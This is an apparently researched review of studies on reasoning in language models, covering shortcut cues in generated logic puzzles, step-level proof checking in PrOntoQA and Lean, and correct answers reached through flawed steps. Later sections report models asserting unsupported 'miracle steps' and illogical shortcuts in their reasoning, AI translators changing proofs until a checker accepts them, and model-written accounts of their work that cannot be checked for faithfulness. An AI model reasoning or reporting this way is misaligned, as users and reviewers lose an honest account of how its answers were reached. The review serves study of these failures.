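The branching factor is a less dependable cue than the number of rules. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) generated new puzzles by both methods and measured how strongly various features correlate with a provable goal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of rules had the expected positive correlation, at 0.28 for rule-first puzzles and 0.42 for label-first ones. The branching factor should have had a negative correlation, but it was weakly positive, at 0.08 and 0.10. This may be because they also changed how they balanced the puzzles by depth. If so, a generator's settings can reverse a cue that seems to follow from logic.

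The strongest correlation they found in rule-first puzzles, 0.49, was with the number of rules that conclude the goal. This count is similar to the matching-rule cue in ProofWriter. In label-first puzzles the same correlation was only 0.09, so a model that learned to count these rules on rule-first puzzles would get little help from them on label-first ones.

Balancing a dataset can also introduce new cues. Zhang and colleagues included equal numbers of puzzles at each depth. Unprovable goals have no proof to measure, so for these they used the length of the failed search backward from the goal. Vompa and Tammet found that in unprovable rule-first puzzles balanced this way, forward chaining from the facts usually runs out of new conclusions after a few rounds. A model can therefore use the number of rounds as a sign of whether the goal is provable.

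### Whether BERT used the number of rules

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a second rule-first dataset in which half the goals were provable at every rule count up to 80. The original rule-first model scored 95.5% on ordinary six-hop puzzles but 88.3% on the balanced ones. They say that only reliance on the rule count can explain this drop. But a model trained on the balanced puzzles also scored lower on them than on ordinary ones, 94.4% against 97.0%, so the balanced puzzles may be a little harder for other reasons. If so, the rule count would explain about 4.6 of the 7.2 points lost.

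The transfer result is more persuasive. On six-hop label-first puzzles, the model trained on balanced data scored 68.1%, up from 57.3%. It had the same amount of training data and no extra help with logic, so removing the cue evidently helped it learn something that works more widely. The same pattern later appeared with T5, another Google model. But 68.1% is far below the 97.0% that the balanced model reached on ordinary rule-first puzzles, so relying on the number of rules was only part of the problem.

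### What it costs to remove a cue

Zhang and colleagues removed the cue by discarding puzzles, and the cost of this is easy to work out. Suppose that *n* puzzles have the same number of rules and that a share *p* of their goals, more than half, are provable. The unprovable ones number *n*(1 − *p*). To balance the labels, keep all of these and an equal number of provable ones, which makes 2*n*(1 − *p*) puzzles in total. The share that survives is 2(1 − *p*), so ending up with *n* balanced puzzles takes

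1 / (2(1 − p))

times as much data to begin with.

For the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, *p* is 0.927, so discarding the surplus leaves 14.6% of them, or 339. Almost all of the 38-rule puzzles survive, because their labels are already nearly balanced. The resulting dataset would therefore have hardly any long puzzles. Keeping the original mix of lengths means multiplying the whole dataset by the factor for the most lopsided rule count. To balance every count up to 80, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the data they needed, 5.6 million puzzles, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They estimated that going up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the data. By the formula, a factor of 100 means that 99.5% of the goals at some rule count have the same label.

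Combining cues makes the labels more lopsided. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% of the goals are provable, and balancing them takes roughly five and a half times the data. If the puzzles also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are provable. Balancing then keeps only 2 × 2.5% = 5% of the puzzles, so it takes 20 times the data. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are provable, so balancing keeps 1.8% and takes about 56 times the data. These multiples are minimums for balancing all three features together, because other combinations may be worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many cues at once is computationally infeasible.

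### Cheaper ways to remove cues

The calculation is right, but it applies only to discarding puzzles. Choosing the goal differently removes many of the same cues with little extra work. *To See the Unseen* (2026) describes a version of the rule-first method that picks a provable goal with probability one half. Suppose the generator writes the facts and rules, works out everything that follows from them, and then tosses a coin to decide whether the goal will be provable. As long as the puzzle contains both provable and unprovable adjectives, each label has a 50% chance whatever the facts and rules are. The number of rules, the number of facts and the branching factor then don't help in guessing the label, alone or in combination.

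This leaves cues that involve the goal itself, such as how many rules have it as their conclusion. Sorting the puzzles by depth afterward could also bring back some of the other cues. Even so, a coin toss at the start would have removed the three cues in the calculation.

To reduce cues related to the goal, Vompa and Tammet paired each puzzle with a nearly identical one that had the opposite label. For example, to make an unprovable goal provable, they added a rule that completes a proof and deleted another rule with the same conclusion, so the rule counts barely changed. Across the paired rule-first data, the correlation between the number of rules and the label fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between the number of rules that conclude with the goal and the label fell from 0.49 to 0.13, so some of this cue remained. Computing the pairs took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, less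 computing than Zhang and colleagues needed to balance a single cue.

The pairs usually improved transfer. Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer networks on rule-first puzzles plus worked derivations, then tested them on label-first puzzles of up to six hops. When the networks answered directly, the pairs raised the average score from 76.9% to 85.1%, with the total number of training puzzles held constant.

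The result was quite different for a network trained only to give labels, without the derivations. It scored 87.9% on new rule-first puzzles, but only 55.7% after training with pairs. Much of the 87.9% probably came from cues, because pairs should not have lowered the score so much if the network had mostly been following the rules. The drop could also have come from pairs making training harder. A similar network that could read the conditions in both directions, as BERT does, fell only from 89.2% to 83.3%.

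### Why BERT did not learn what it could represent

The hand-built BERT and the trained one have the same architecture, so the failure lies in the parameters that training finds. In slides for a talk, *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Van den Broeck (2024), who co-wrote the SimpleLogic paper, previewed a result in which a model that starts with parameters that already carry out the correct procedure unlearns it when trained further on examples. The slides include the comment "We don't understand what is going on."

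György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. The usual training method keeps adjusting a model to make it more confident even after all its answers are right. They show that in a much simpler task, comparing two binary numbers, this can teach a model an incorrect rule that still fits the examples well. They expect something similar with logic puzzles but have not shown it.

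The same task shows why a high score is weak evidence of which rule a model has learned. Suppose one rule answers yes when the first number is larger than the second, and another also answers yes when they are equal. For random numbers of 20 binary digits, the two rules disagree about once in a million cases. There is about a 91% chance that 100,000 training examples include no equal pair, and then no training method could determine from them which rule is correct.

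This makes the result for BERT less paradoxical than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues found it baffling that a model could fail after training on data that covers the whole problem space, but the data covers it only in the sense that any puzzle could have come up. Van den Broeck puts the number of possible SimpleLogic puzzles at about 10^360, and each dataset had 560,000. BERT could be wrong on a vast number of puzzles that its training method would almost never generate, and those may be common under the other method.

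### Larger models and written steps

Van den Broeck doubts that larger models would solve the problem, because the small ones are already 99% accurate on their training distribution. That leaves few errors for training to correct, so training would do little to stop a larger model from relying on cues. Vompa and Tammet found that size can help when the training changes too. They trained networks of up to 128 layers with opposite-label pairs and worked derivations. On label-first puzzles of up to six hops, the deepest networks did about as well when answering directly as when writing out the steps. Eight layers should be enough for six hops by the construction in the 2022 proof, so learning the procedure took far more layers than representing it. Writing out the steps still worked better on puzzles of more than six hops, which were deeper than any in the training data.

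General-purpose models do badly on these puzzles when they have to answer immediately. Vompa and Tammet gave several open models of around 30 billion parameters one example each and asked for only a label. Accuracy fell to chance on label-first puzzles with two or more hops, and below 70% on rule-first puzzles with more than two. Unlike BERT, these models had not trained on thousands of puzzles from either generator, so they had no chance to learn its particular cues that way. PaLM also had only a handful of demonstrations to learn from on ProofWriter, so any cues it exploited there must have been simple or already known to it from elsewhere.

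Writing out the steps changes the results a great deal. One of the open models, Qwen 3 30B, stayed above 90% on both kinds of puzzle when it reasoned step by step. György and colleagues trained a ten-layer network to write out forward chaining on rule-first puzzles. It scored 100% on new rule-first puzzles and 99.9% on label-first ones, much better than the same network trained to answer directly. They also chose a provable goal half the time, so cues from the facts and rules alone cannot explain these scores. Both studies scored only the labels, but near-equal accuracy on puzzles from two generators is good evidence that the written steps helped produce the answers.

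## Proofs checked by machine on problems built to remove cues

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated logic problems designed to block guessing and wrote a program to check each step of a model's chain. Across 48 experiments, label accuracy rose and fell with a lenient measure of proof accuracy, and they concluded that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability. Kazemi and colleagues took a less favorable view, having found correct proofs for only 28% of the correct labels they sampled. Saparov and He's data partly support their conclusion, but much of the agreement between label accuracy and proof accuracy follows automatically from the lenient measure.

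### From a hierarchy of concepts to a question

Each problem in the PrOntoQA dataset uses a hierarchy of three to ten concepts, each a subtype of the next. In the paper's main example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, mammals are vertebrates and vertebrates are animals. Some concepts also have a property. Carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded and animals are multicellular.

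The generator picks a starting concept at random and creates an individual of that kind, in this case Fae, who is a cat. It then moves up the hierarchy for the required number of hops. Fae's problem has two, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to "not herbivorous", so the proof's conclusion is that Fae is not herbivorous. A coin toss decides whether the question states this conclusion, which makes the label True, or its negation, which makes the label False. Here the question is "True or false: Fae is not herbivorous", so the label is True.

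Every problem has a single correct proof, and each inference uses modus ponens, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat".

### Distractor sentences and the word "not"

Without further precautions, the answers to these problems are easy to guess. Suppose the question is whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate. Only one sentence in the conditions has the form "Every … is a vertebrate" or "Every … is not a vertebrate". A model can answer by finding that sentence and checking whether it contains "not", without establishing that it applies to cats. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got almost every label right on these problems.

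Saparov and He blocked this shortcut by adding a distractor sentence, which gives the opposite property to a new concept outside the hierarchy. If one condition is that every mammal is a vertebrate, the distractor might be "Every insect is not a vertebrate". The model then has to work out which sentence applies to Sally.

The problems still contain a subtler cue, because the distractor's concept appears in only one sentence, whereas any concept in the hierarchy that has a property appears in at least two, one giving the property and one linking the concept to a neighbor. In a printed problem about whether Alex is hot, for example, the distractor "Every yumpus is hot" is the only mention of yumpuses. A model could discard that sentence and answer from the other one about being hot. InstructGPT probably did not use this shortcut, since it would work equally well at any number of hops and InstructGPT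 did much worse on some of the longer problems. A model trained on thousands of such problems might learn to use it.

The coin toss does not automatically remove the "not" cue found in ProofWriter. Let *q* be the share of proofs whose conclusion contains "not". A question contains "not" either because the conclusion does and the generator kept it (probability *q*/2, label True), or because the conclusion does not and the generator negated it (probability (1 − *q*)/2, label False). Therefore

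P(True | question contains "not") = q, and P(True | question does not) = 1 − q.

The presence of "not" in a question doesn't help predict the label if half of the conclusions contain the word, but it predicts the label perfectly if none do, as in the four ProofWriter puzzles that Kazemi and colleagues printed. Saparov and He do not report *q*. In the two problems with invented concepts that they print in full, 6 of the 16 properties in the hierarchies contain "not". If conclusions had the same mix, answering False whenever the question contains "not" and True otherwise would score 62.5%. Sixteen properties are too few to rule out an even split, but the cue is probably much weaker than in ProofWriter.

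### How the program grades a step

The program translates each sentence of the model's chain of thought back into logic, using the same simple grammar that produced the problem. It then tests whether each statement follows from the problem's conditions and the model's earlier statements, and grades each step on validity, atomicity and usefulness.

A step is strictly valid if modus ponens is enough to prove it, and broadly valid if it needs a stronger rule. Saparov and He saw only one stronger rule in use, which merges two general statements, such as "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals", into "cats are mammals". A step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of a rule. A step is misleading if it starts from statements in the correct proof but reaches a statement that isn't in that proof.

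| What the model writes about Fae | Validity | Atomic? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fae is a carnivore", after stating that cats are carnivores | Strict | Yes | Yes |
| "Fae is a mammal", after stating that carnivores are mammals | Strict | Yes | No, misleading |
| "Fae is a carnivore", without stating the rule | Strict | No | Yes |
| "Fae is a mammal", without stating the rule | Strict | No | No, misleading |
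| "Every cat is not herbivorous" | Broad | No | Yes |
| "Every cat is a mammal" | Broad | No | No, misleading |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid | – | – |

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the conditions to the conclusion. The strict measure accepts only steps like the one in the top row. The "skip" measure also accepts useful steps that leave something out, "broad" also accepts broadly valid steps, and "valid", the most lenient, also accepts both kinds. Under all four measures, a correct proof can contain invalid steps if they are not on that path.

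### What the 48 experiments found

Each experiment used 400 problems, with eight demonstrations in every prompt. Saparov and He varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the sentences and the kind of hierarchy, which made 18 combinations. They ran all 18 on text-davinci-002, the strongest InstructGPT model. The other 30 experiments used five smaller or earlier GPT-3 models, none of which did better than chance.

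Label accuracy tracked the "skip" and "valid" measures well and the strict and "broad" ones poorly. Saparov and He infer that the strict measure underestimates reasoning, which is reasonable because people also skip obvious steps. Even a low rate of skipping makes many proofs fail the strict measure. In the five-hop experiments with invented concepts, 2.4% of the steps were not atomic. If skips were independent, about 23% of full five-hop chains, which have 11 sentences, would contain at least one.

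The case for the lenient measure is partly circular. Saparov and He prefer it because it agrees best with the labels, then treat that agreement as evidence that the labels measure reasoning. The measure is also very easy to satisfy. The correct conclusion always follows from the conditions, so by their published procedure a chain consisting only of "Fae is not herbivorous" would pass as a proof with skipped steps. A model that picked at random between that sentence and "Fae is herbivorous" would pass half the time. The lenient measure therefore mainly records whether the chain states the right conclusion, and comparing that conclusion with the question is enough to determine the label.

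The breakdown of individual steps is better evidence for their view. In the five-hop experiments with invented concepts, text-davinci-002 had no relevant knowledge, yet about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and only about 6% invalid. It was mostly applying the rules, even when it failed to reach the goal.

The correlation is also calculated across experiments, so it does not show how often a correct answer has a sound proof. Suppose three experiments had label accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% and proof accuracies of 30%, 45% and 60%. The correlation would be perfect, but between a third and a half of the correct labels would lack a correct proof. Mixing one capable model with five that performed at chance also tends to strengthen a correlation, because the weak models score low on both measures.

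### True, false and fictional concepts

Most of the evidence about reasoning comes from problems whose concepts have made-up names such as "wumpus", so that the model cannot answer from memory. For comparison, Saparov and He also used "true" hierarchies, which match the real world, and "false" ones, which arrange real concepts at random and can include statements such as "All mammals are cats".

The model did about as well with false hierarchies as with fictional ones, or slightly worse. It did much better with true ones, where its accuracy did not drop between three and five hops. Saparov and He found that it was using background knowledge to skip hops. A model that has learned in training that cats are vertebrates can skip the steps through carnivores and mammals. The lenient measure counts this as a sound proof with skipped steps, because the conditions in a true hierarchy imply any correct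 facts the model has learned about its concepts. Label accuracy and lenient proof accuracy can therefore both be high even when the model derives little from the conditions.

The prompts may also have helped. The true hierarchies came from only three, written by hand. If each was equally likely to be chosen, the chance that at least one of the eight demonstrations used the same hierarchy as the test problem was 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. The model could have copied some of its steps from a demonstration.

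### How this fits with the ProofWriter result

Kazemi and colleagues checked proofs by hand and rejected those with invented facts. Under Saparov and He's lenient rule, PaLM's bare claim that the bear likes the cow would pass because the conditions imply it, and the chain about Erin would pass because it quotes the deciding fact. At least two of the four bad proofs that Kazemi and colleagues print would therefore count as correct, and the 28% figure would probably have been much higher.

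The problems also differed in what happened when the model strayed from the correct proof. In Alex's problem, text-davinci-002 correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus. The conditions state that dumpuses are not hot, which was enough to answer the question, but the model kept moving up the hierarchy of concepts. At the top it invented a rule, went round in a circle and concluded that Alex is feisty, so it answered True when the correct label was False. Across the experiments, the first mistake in a failed proof was usually a valid but misleading step, like the move up from dumpus, which is why the title calls the models greedy.

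In another printed problem, the question is whether Polly is angry. Two sampled chains omit the rule that settles the question and later include an invented one under which Polly is not angry. The only sentence in the conditions that contains "not angry" is the distractor, so it may have led the model to the wrong conclusion. Saparov and He chose these cases to illustrate errors, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. But they suggest how both studies could be right. When a model invents a rule, the cues in ProofWriter favor the correct label, while the distractor in PrOntoQA favors the wrong one. Bad reasoning would then lower label accuracy in PrOntoQA but not in ProofWriter.

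PaLM's scores fit this account. Kazemi and colleagues ran the same chain-of-thought method on the fictional version of PrOntoQA, where LAMBADA's label accuracy on five-hop problems was 37% higher than chain-of-thought prompting's in relative terms. Since LAMBADA cannot have scored above 100%, chain-of-thought prompting scored at most 73%. But on two-label ProofWriter, chain-of-thought prompting was competitive with LAMBADA and lost little accuracy on longer proofs. PrOntoQA may simply be harder, because its problems contain more wrong turns. Kazemi and colleagues hand-checked proofs only on ProofWriter, so there is no comparison of one model's proofs on both datasets under the same check.

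### Proofs written in Lean

Saparov and He's program can parse only sentences that fit its small grammar. Models can now write whole proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program called the kernel checks every step, so stating the conclusion without a proof fails the check. The exception is the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, but a checker can easily confirm that none remain.

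Machine-checked proofs now cover major theorems. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people understand them. The best understood is a proof that the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity can break down in finite time, which has both a readable paper and a Lean version. The corresponding result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, also has a paper and a Lean version. Its general strategy is clear, but the paper needs rewriting. For the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an internal AI model produced only an enormous Lean proof, and mathematicians had to start extracting its strategy from the code. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, say that a proof can be logically complete without being intelligible to mathematicians, and the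 Lean proof of the Riemann result came close to that extreme.

A Lean check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel works. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers added four more kernels after bugs in the kernel became known in August 2026. Users can now run a proof through several checkers, and one of the new kernels has its own machine-checked proof of consistency.

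Checking a proof by machine does not show that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, illustrates this with an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The attempted statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. The same post estimates that about 38 of 290 Lean files that OpenAI released with mathematics papers in October 2026 do not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that they did. A reader who took the existence of a Lean file as proof of the main theorem would also be relying on a surface cue.

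Lean's developers provide a tool called the comparator, which checks that a submitted proof establishes the exact theorem someone has already written in a trusted setting. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes such a check on OpenAI's proof that the Fourier transform needs about N√(log N) operations in a standard model of computation, fewer than the N log N of the usual algorithm. A blogger rebuilt the proof in about four hours and found no gaps or added axioms. All 241 relevant definitions and other constants matched the intended statement. When the blogger changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed, as it should have.

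A valid Lean proof also does not show that an accompanying explanation in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They find that the Lean proof and the written proof of OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes result do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the written argument must be checked separately. This is similar to the problem with PaLM's proofs, where the label was correct but the chain of thought did not support it.

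A Lean proof also does not record how the model found the argument. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. According to its announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model formalized each argument in Lean only after people had used the model to prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI also released a model-generated account of how each proof came together. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that the reasoning behind this account is unpublished, so outsiders cannot test whether it is faithful. Similarly, Scientific American reported that Lean all but guarantees that the September Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but this has no bearing on the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's allegation, which OpenAI denies, that the company took up the problem after learning of the method he was using.

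Willison points out that OpenAI also did not disclose how many other problems its model had attempted without success. The ten checked proofs are sound however many attempts failed, but without that number readers cannot judge how reliably the model reasons.

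## Correct answers graded step by step in mathematics and science

Models write most of their solutions to mathematics and science problems in prose, which Lean cannot check, so researchers have people or other models grade the steps. In these studies, the share of correct answers with a faulty step ranges from about 1% to just over 50%. Much of this spread comes from how the researchers chose the problems and what they counted as an error.

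### One wrong solution, line by line

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, print in full a false positive from Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up 2 units, then reflected in the y-axis. Applying this process six times takes a starting point S₀ to S₆ = (−7, −1), and the task is to find S₀.

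To get from S₆ back to S₅, the model should have undone all three operations. It undid only the last one and called the result S₅, then undid the next and called that S₄, and so on.

| Point | What the model undid | Model's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ | Reflection in the y-axis | (7, −1) | (7, 3) |
| S₄ | Move up 2 units | (7, −3) | (−7, −1) |
| S₃ | Reflection in the x-axis | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
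| S₂ | Reflection in the y-axis | (−7, 3) | (−7, −1) |
| S₁ | Move up 2 units | (−7, 1) | (7, 3) |
| S₀ | Reflection in the x-axis | (−7, −1) | (−7, −1) |

By the last line, the model had undone the process only twice. Its answer is still correct because two applications of this particular process return any point to where it started, so undoing it twice has the same effect as undoing it six times. This fact appears nowhere in the model's reasoning. If the problem had specified four applications, the same method would have given (−7, 3), but the correct answer would still have been (−7, −1).

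A second version of the model, which also earned rewards for its steps, reasoned correctly that two applications cancel, so S₀ must equal S₆. It then added an unnecessary check, and in one place wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues count this solution as a false positive too, with the same weight in their rate as the first, though only the first lacks a valid argument for its answer.

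### Kinds of faulty step

To classify such errors, Mang and colleagues had the first version of the model write four solutions to each of 170 problems. The problems came from two American school contests (AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) and two broader collections (MATH500 and OlympiadBench). Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed error categories, and four doctoral students then graded the solutions and refined the categories.

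| Kind of error | Count | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writes the correct value after steps that do not lead to it |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
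| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when only the size of x matters |

The most common error is one of the mildest, and many teachers would take off a single mark for it. Miracle steps are more serious. In one example, the model was asked to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then proposed the correct pair with no derivation. Mathematicians often guess a solution too, but they then prove that it works. The model checked its guess only at n = 1, and its argument that no other pair exists contains a false calculation that, if correct, would have ruled out its own answer.

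Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a solution that contained no mathematics. Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, was answering an AIME problem about pairs of subsets. It wrote seven headed steps describing what a solver might do, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

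Other unsound solutions look much more like proofs. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for what they call illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work. It then said that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. When the researchers showed Claude this step in a separate conversation, it judged the deduction obviously invalid.

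### Why the rates differ

Harder problems tend to produce more false positives. When Mang and colleagues compared human and model graders, the human graders judged 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the first version of Qwen3-4B to be false positives. For the two versions together, the rate was 14% on MATH500 and 53% on OlympiadBench. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the specialist mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Their human graders looked for skipped reasoning and for logical, calculation and conceptual errors, but could ignore slips that did not affect the answer. They found that general-purpose Llama models had higher false-positive rates on AIME problems than specialist Qwen models, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters.

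When a model solves fewer problems soundly, lucky answers make up a larger share of its correct ones, even if its guesses are no more likely to be right. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts with unsound reasoning still reach the right answer. If the model solves 80% of the problems soundly, lucky answers make up only 0.5% of its correct ones. If it solves 10% soundly, they make up about 15%.

A model that attempts a problem many times is more likely to reach the right answer by luck. Wang, Yang and colleagues sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and used another model to choose among them. Accuracy rose with more attempts, but scores based on final answers remained higher than scores given after people had read the steps. False positives were even more common under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer.

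AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the chance that 1,024 random guesses include the right one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. With that many attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model found a solution that Gemini accepted for 26.7% of the problems. Counting only final answers raised the score by 31.2 points to about 58%, slightly below the score expected from random guessing. Pass@1,024 on this contest is therefore very weak evidence of reasoning unless someone also reads the steps.

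Some of the high rates come from problems chosen because they had already produced false positives. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then gave each problem once to four stronger models and had people grade the solutions. False positives made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates show that stronger models make such errors too, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in mathematics generally. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and 30% to 66% for o4-mini.

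Many of these errors were lapses of rigor. On one problem, Gemini and Claude noticed a repeating pattern and relied on it without proving that it continues, which is a sensible tactic in a contest that marks only the answer. o4-mini's solutions were so terse that the graders had trouble telling whether the reasoning was sound, which may have raised its rate.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They kept 215 Putnam problems whose answers are not easy to guess and looked only at solutions with correct answers. They counted a step as a shortcut if the written argument depended on it, it was obviously invalid, and the model never marked it as invalid or retracted it. A version of Claude screened the steps, and one researcher reviewed every solution it flagged. The researcher confirmed shortcuts in 13 of 69 correct answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 from the same model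 with extended thinking, and 2 of 172 from DeepSeek-R1. The team regards these rates as lower bounds.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics solutions, used yet another definition of an error, counting any false statement, even one that the model later corrected. The 237 solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered the same 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Physicists graded 174 of the solutions, two models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

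Of the 154 correct answers, 24 came with a false statement, or 16%. Most of these statements did no harm to the argument:

- In eight solutions, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach.
- In seven, the error was in a side claim that the answer did not need.
- In seven, a numerical or algebraic mistake left the result unchanged. In one of these, the same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out.
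- In two, the model had no valid argument for its answer.

In the last two cases, the model reached the correct answer by luck. One question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls. The other asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the values above zero come in identical pairs. Two of them differ slightly, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model's count was right.

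These two cases are 1.3% of the correct answers and 0.8% of all solutions. The count probably leaves out some unsound reasoning, because Yeadon and colleagues did not mark a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked support. Under this rule, they might well have accepted Claude's true statement that the Putnam equation has no solutions for larger n, and they might also have accepted a miracle step that leads straight to a correct formula. The physics count covers mainly false statements, while the Putnam count covers bad inferences, including those with true conclusions.

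*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample and the least certain grades. A panel of four models graded 1,920 solutions that nemotron-3-super, an open model from Nvidia, wrote for AIME 2026 problems. The panel found at least a minor defect in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with correct answers, or 33%. The 1,536 solutions averaged 0.17 defects that the panel called fatal, so at most 17% of them can have had a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects.

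Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, and the solutions averaged 154 steps. If the panel wrongly flagged one sound step in 400, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 32% of flawless solutions of that length. On a set of contest solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps, nearly the same panel wrongly flagged about 14% of the sound steps. The panel's per-step false-alarm rate on AIME must have been far lower, but false alarms could still account for much of the 33%.

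| Study and sample | Correct answers | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B on four benchmarks | 403 | 152 | 38% |
| Mang and colleagues, o4-mini on selected problems | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Mang and colleagues, GPT-5 on selected problems | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 | 1% |
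| Yeadon and colleagues, any false statement | 154 | 24 | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, no valid argument | 154 | 2 | 1% |
| Wang, Singh and colleagues, model graders only | 1,536 | 505 | 33% |

### How well graders agree

Human and model graders usually agree on whether an answer is right, but they agree less about the steps. In the physics study, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions that both had graded, and on whether the solution contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only about half the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that had correct answers but contained errors, so another physicist might have counted noticeably more or fewer of them.

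Gemini 2.5 Pro was a stricter grader than people in the miracle-steps study. Across both versions of Qwen3-4B, human graders judged 304 of 859 correct answers (35%) to be false positives, while Gemini flagged 388 (45%). People judged 93 of the solutions Gemini flagged (24%) to be sound. Mang and colleagues cite Gemini's precision of 98.1% as evidence that it rarely flags sound solutions, but that figure covers only the solutions it passed. This matters for their later results, including the pass@1,024 figures, because they rely on Gemini alone.

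Two judges can also agree on nearly every step and still differ widely on which solutions contain shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their Putnam screening with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the first judge on 98.3% of the steps. Yet it found shortcuts in 24 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers and 17 of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 13 and 2 after the original screening and hand review. Most steps are plainly fine, so the few disagreements can cover most of the suspicious ones. A hand review might have ruled out some of the extra cases.

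Model graders also rely on the final answer, which makes them weakest at catching flawed reasoning that reaches a correct one. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in solutions with and without seeing the correct answer. When they saw it, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but their detection rate for flawed solutions with correct answers fell by 8 points, which could be chance. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of solutions that seven of the models flagged was 66 points lower than when they saw the true answer.

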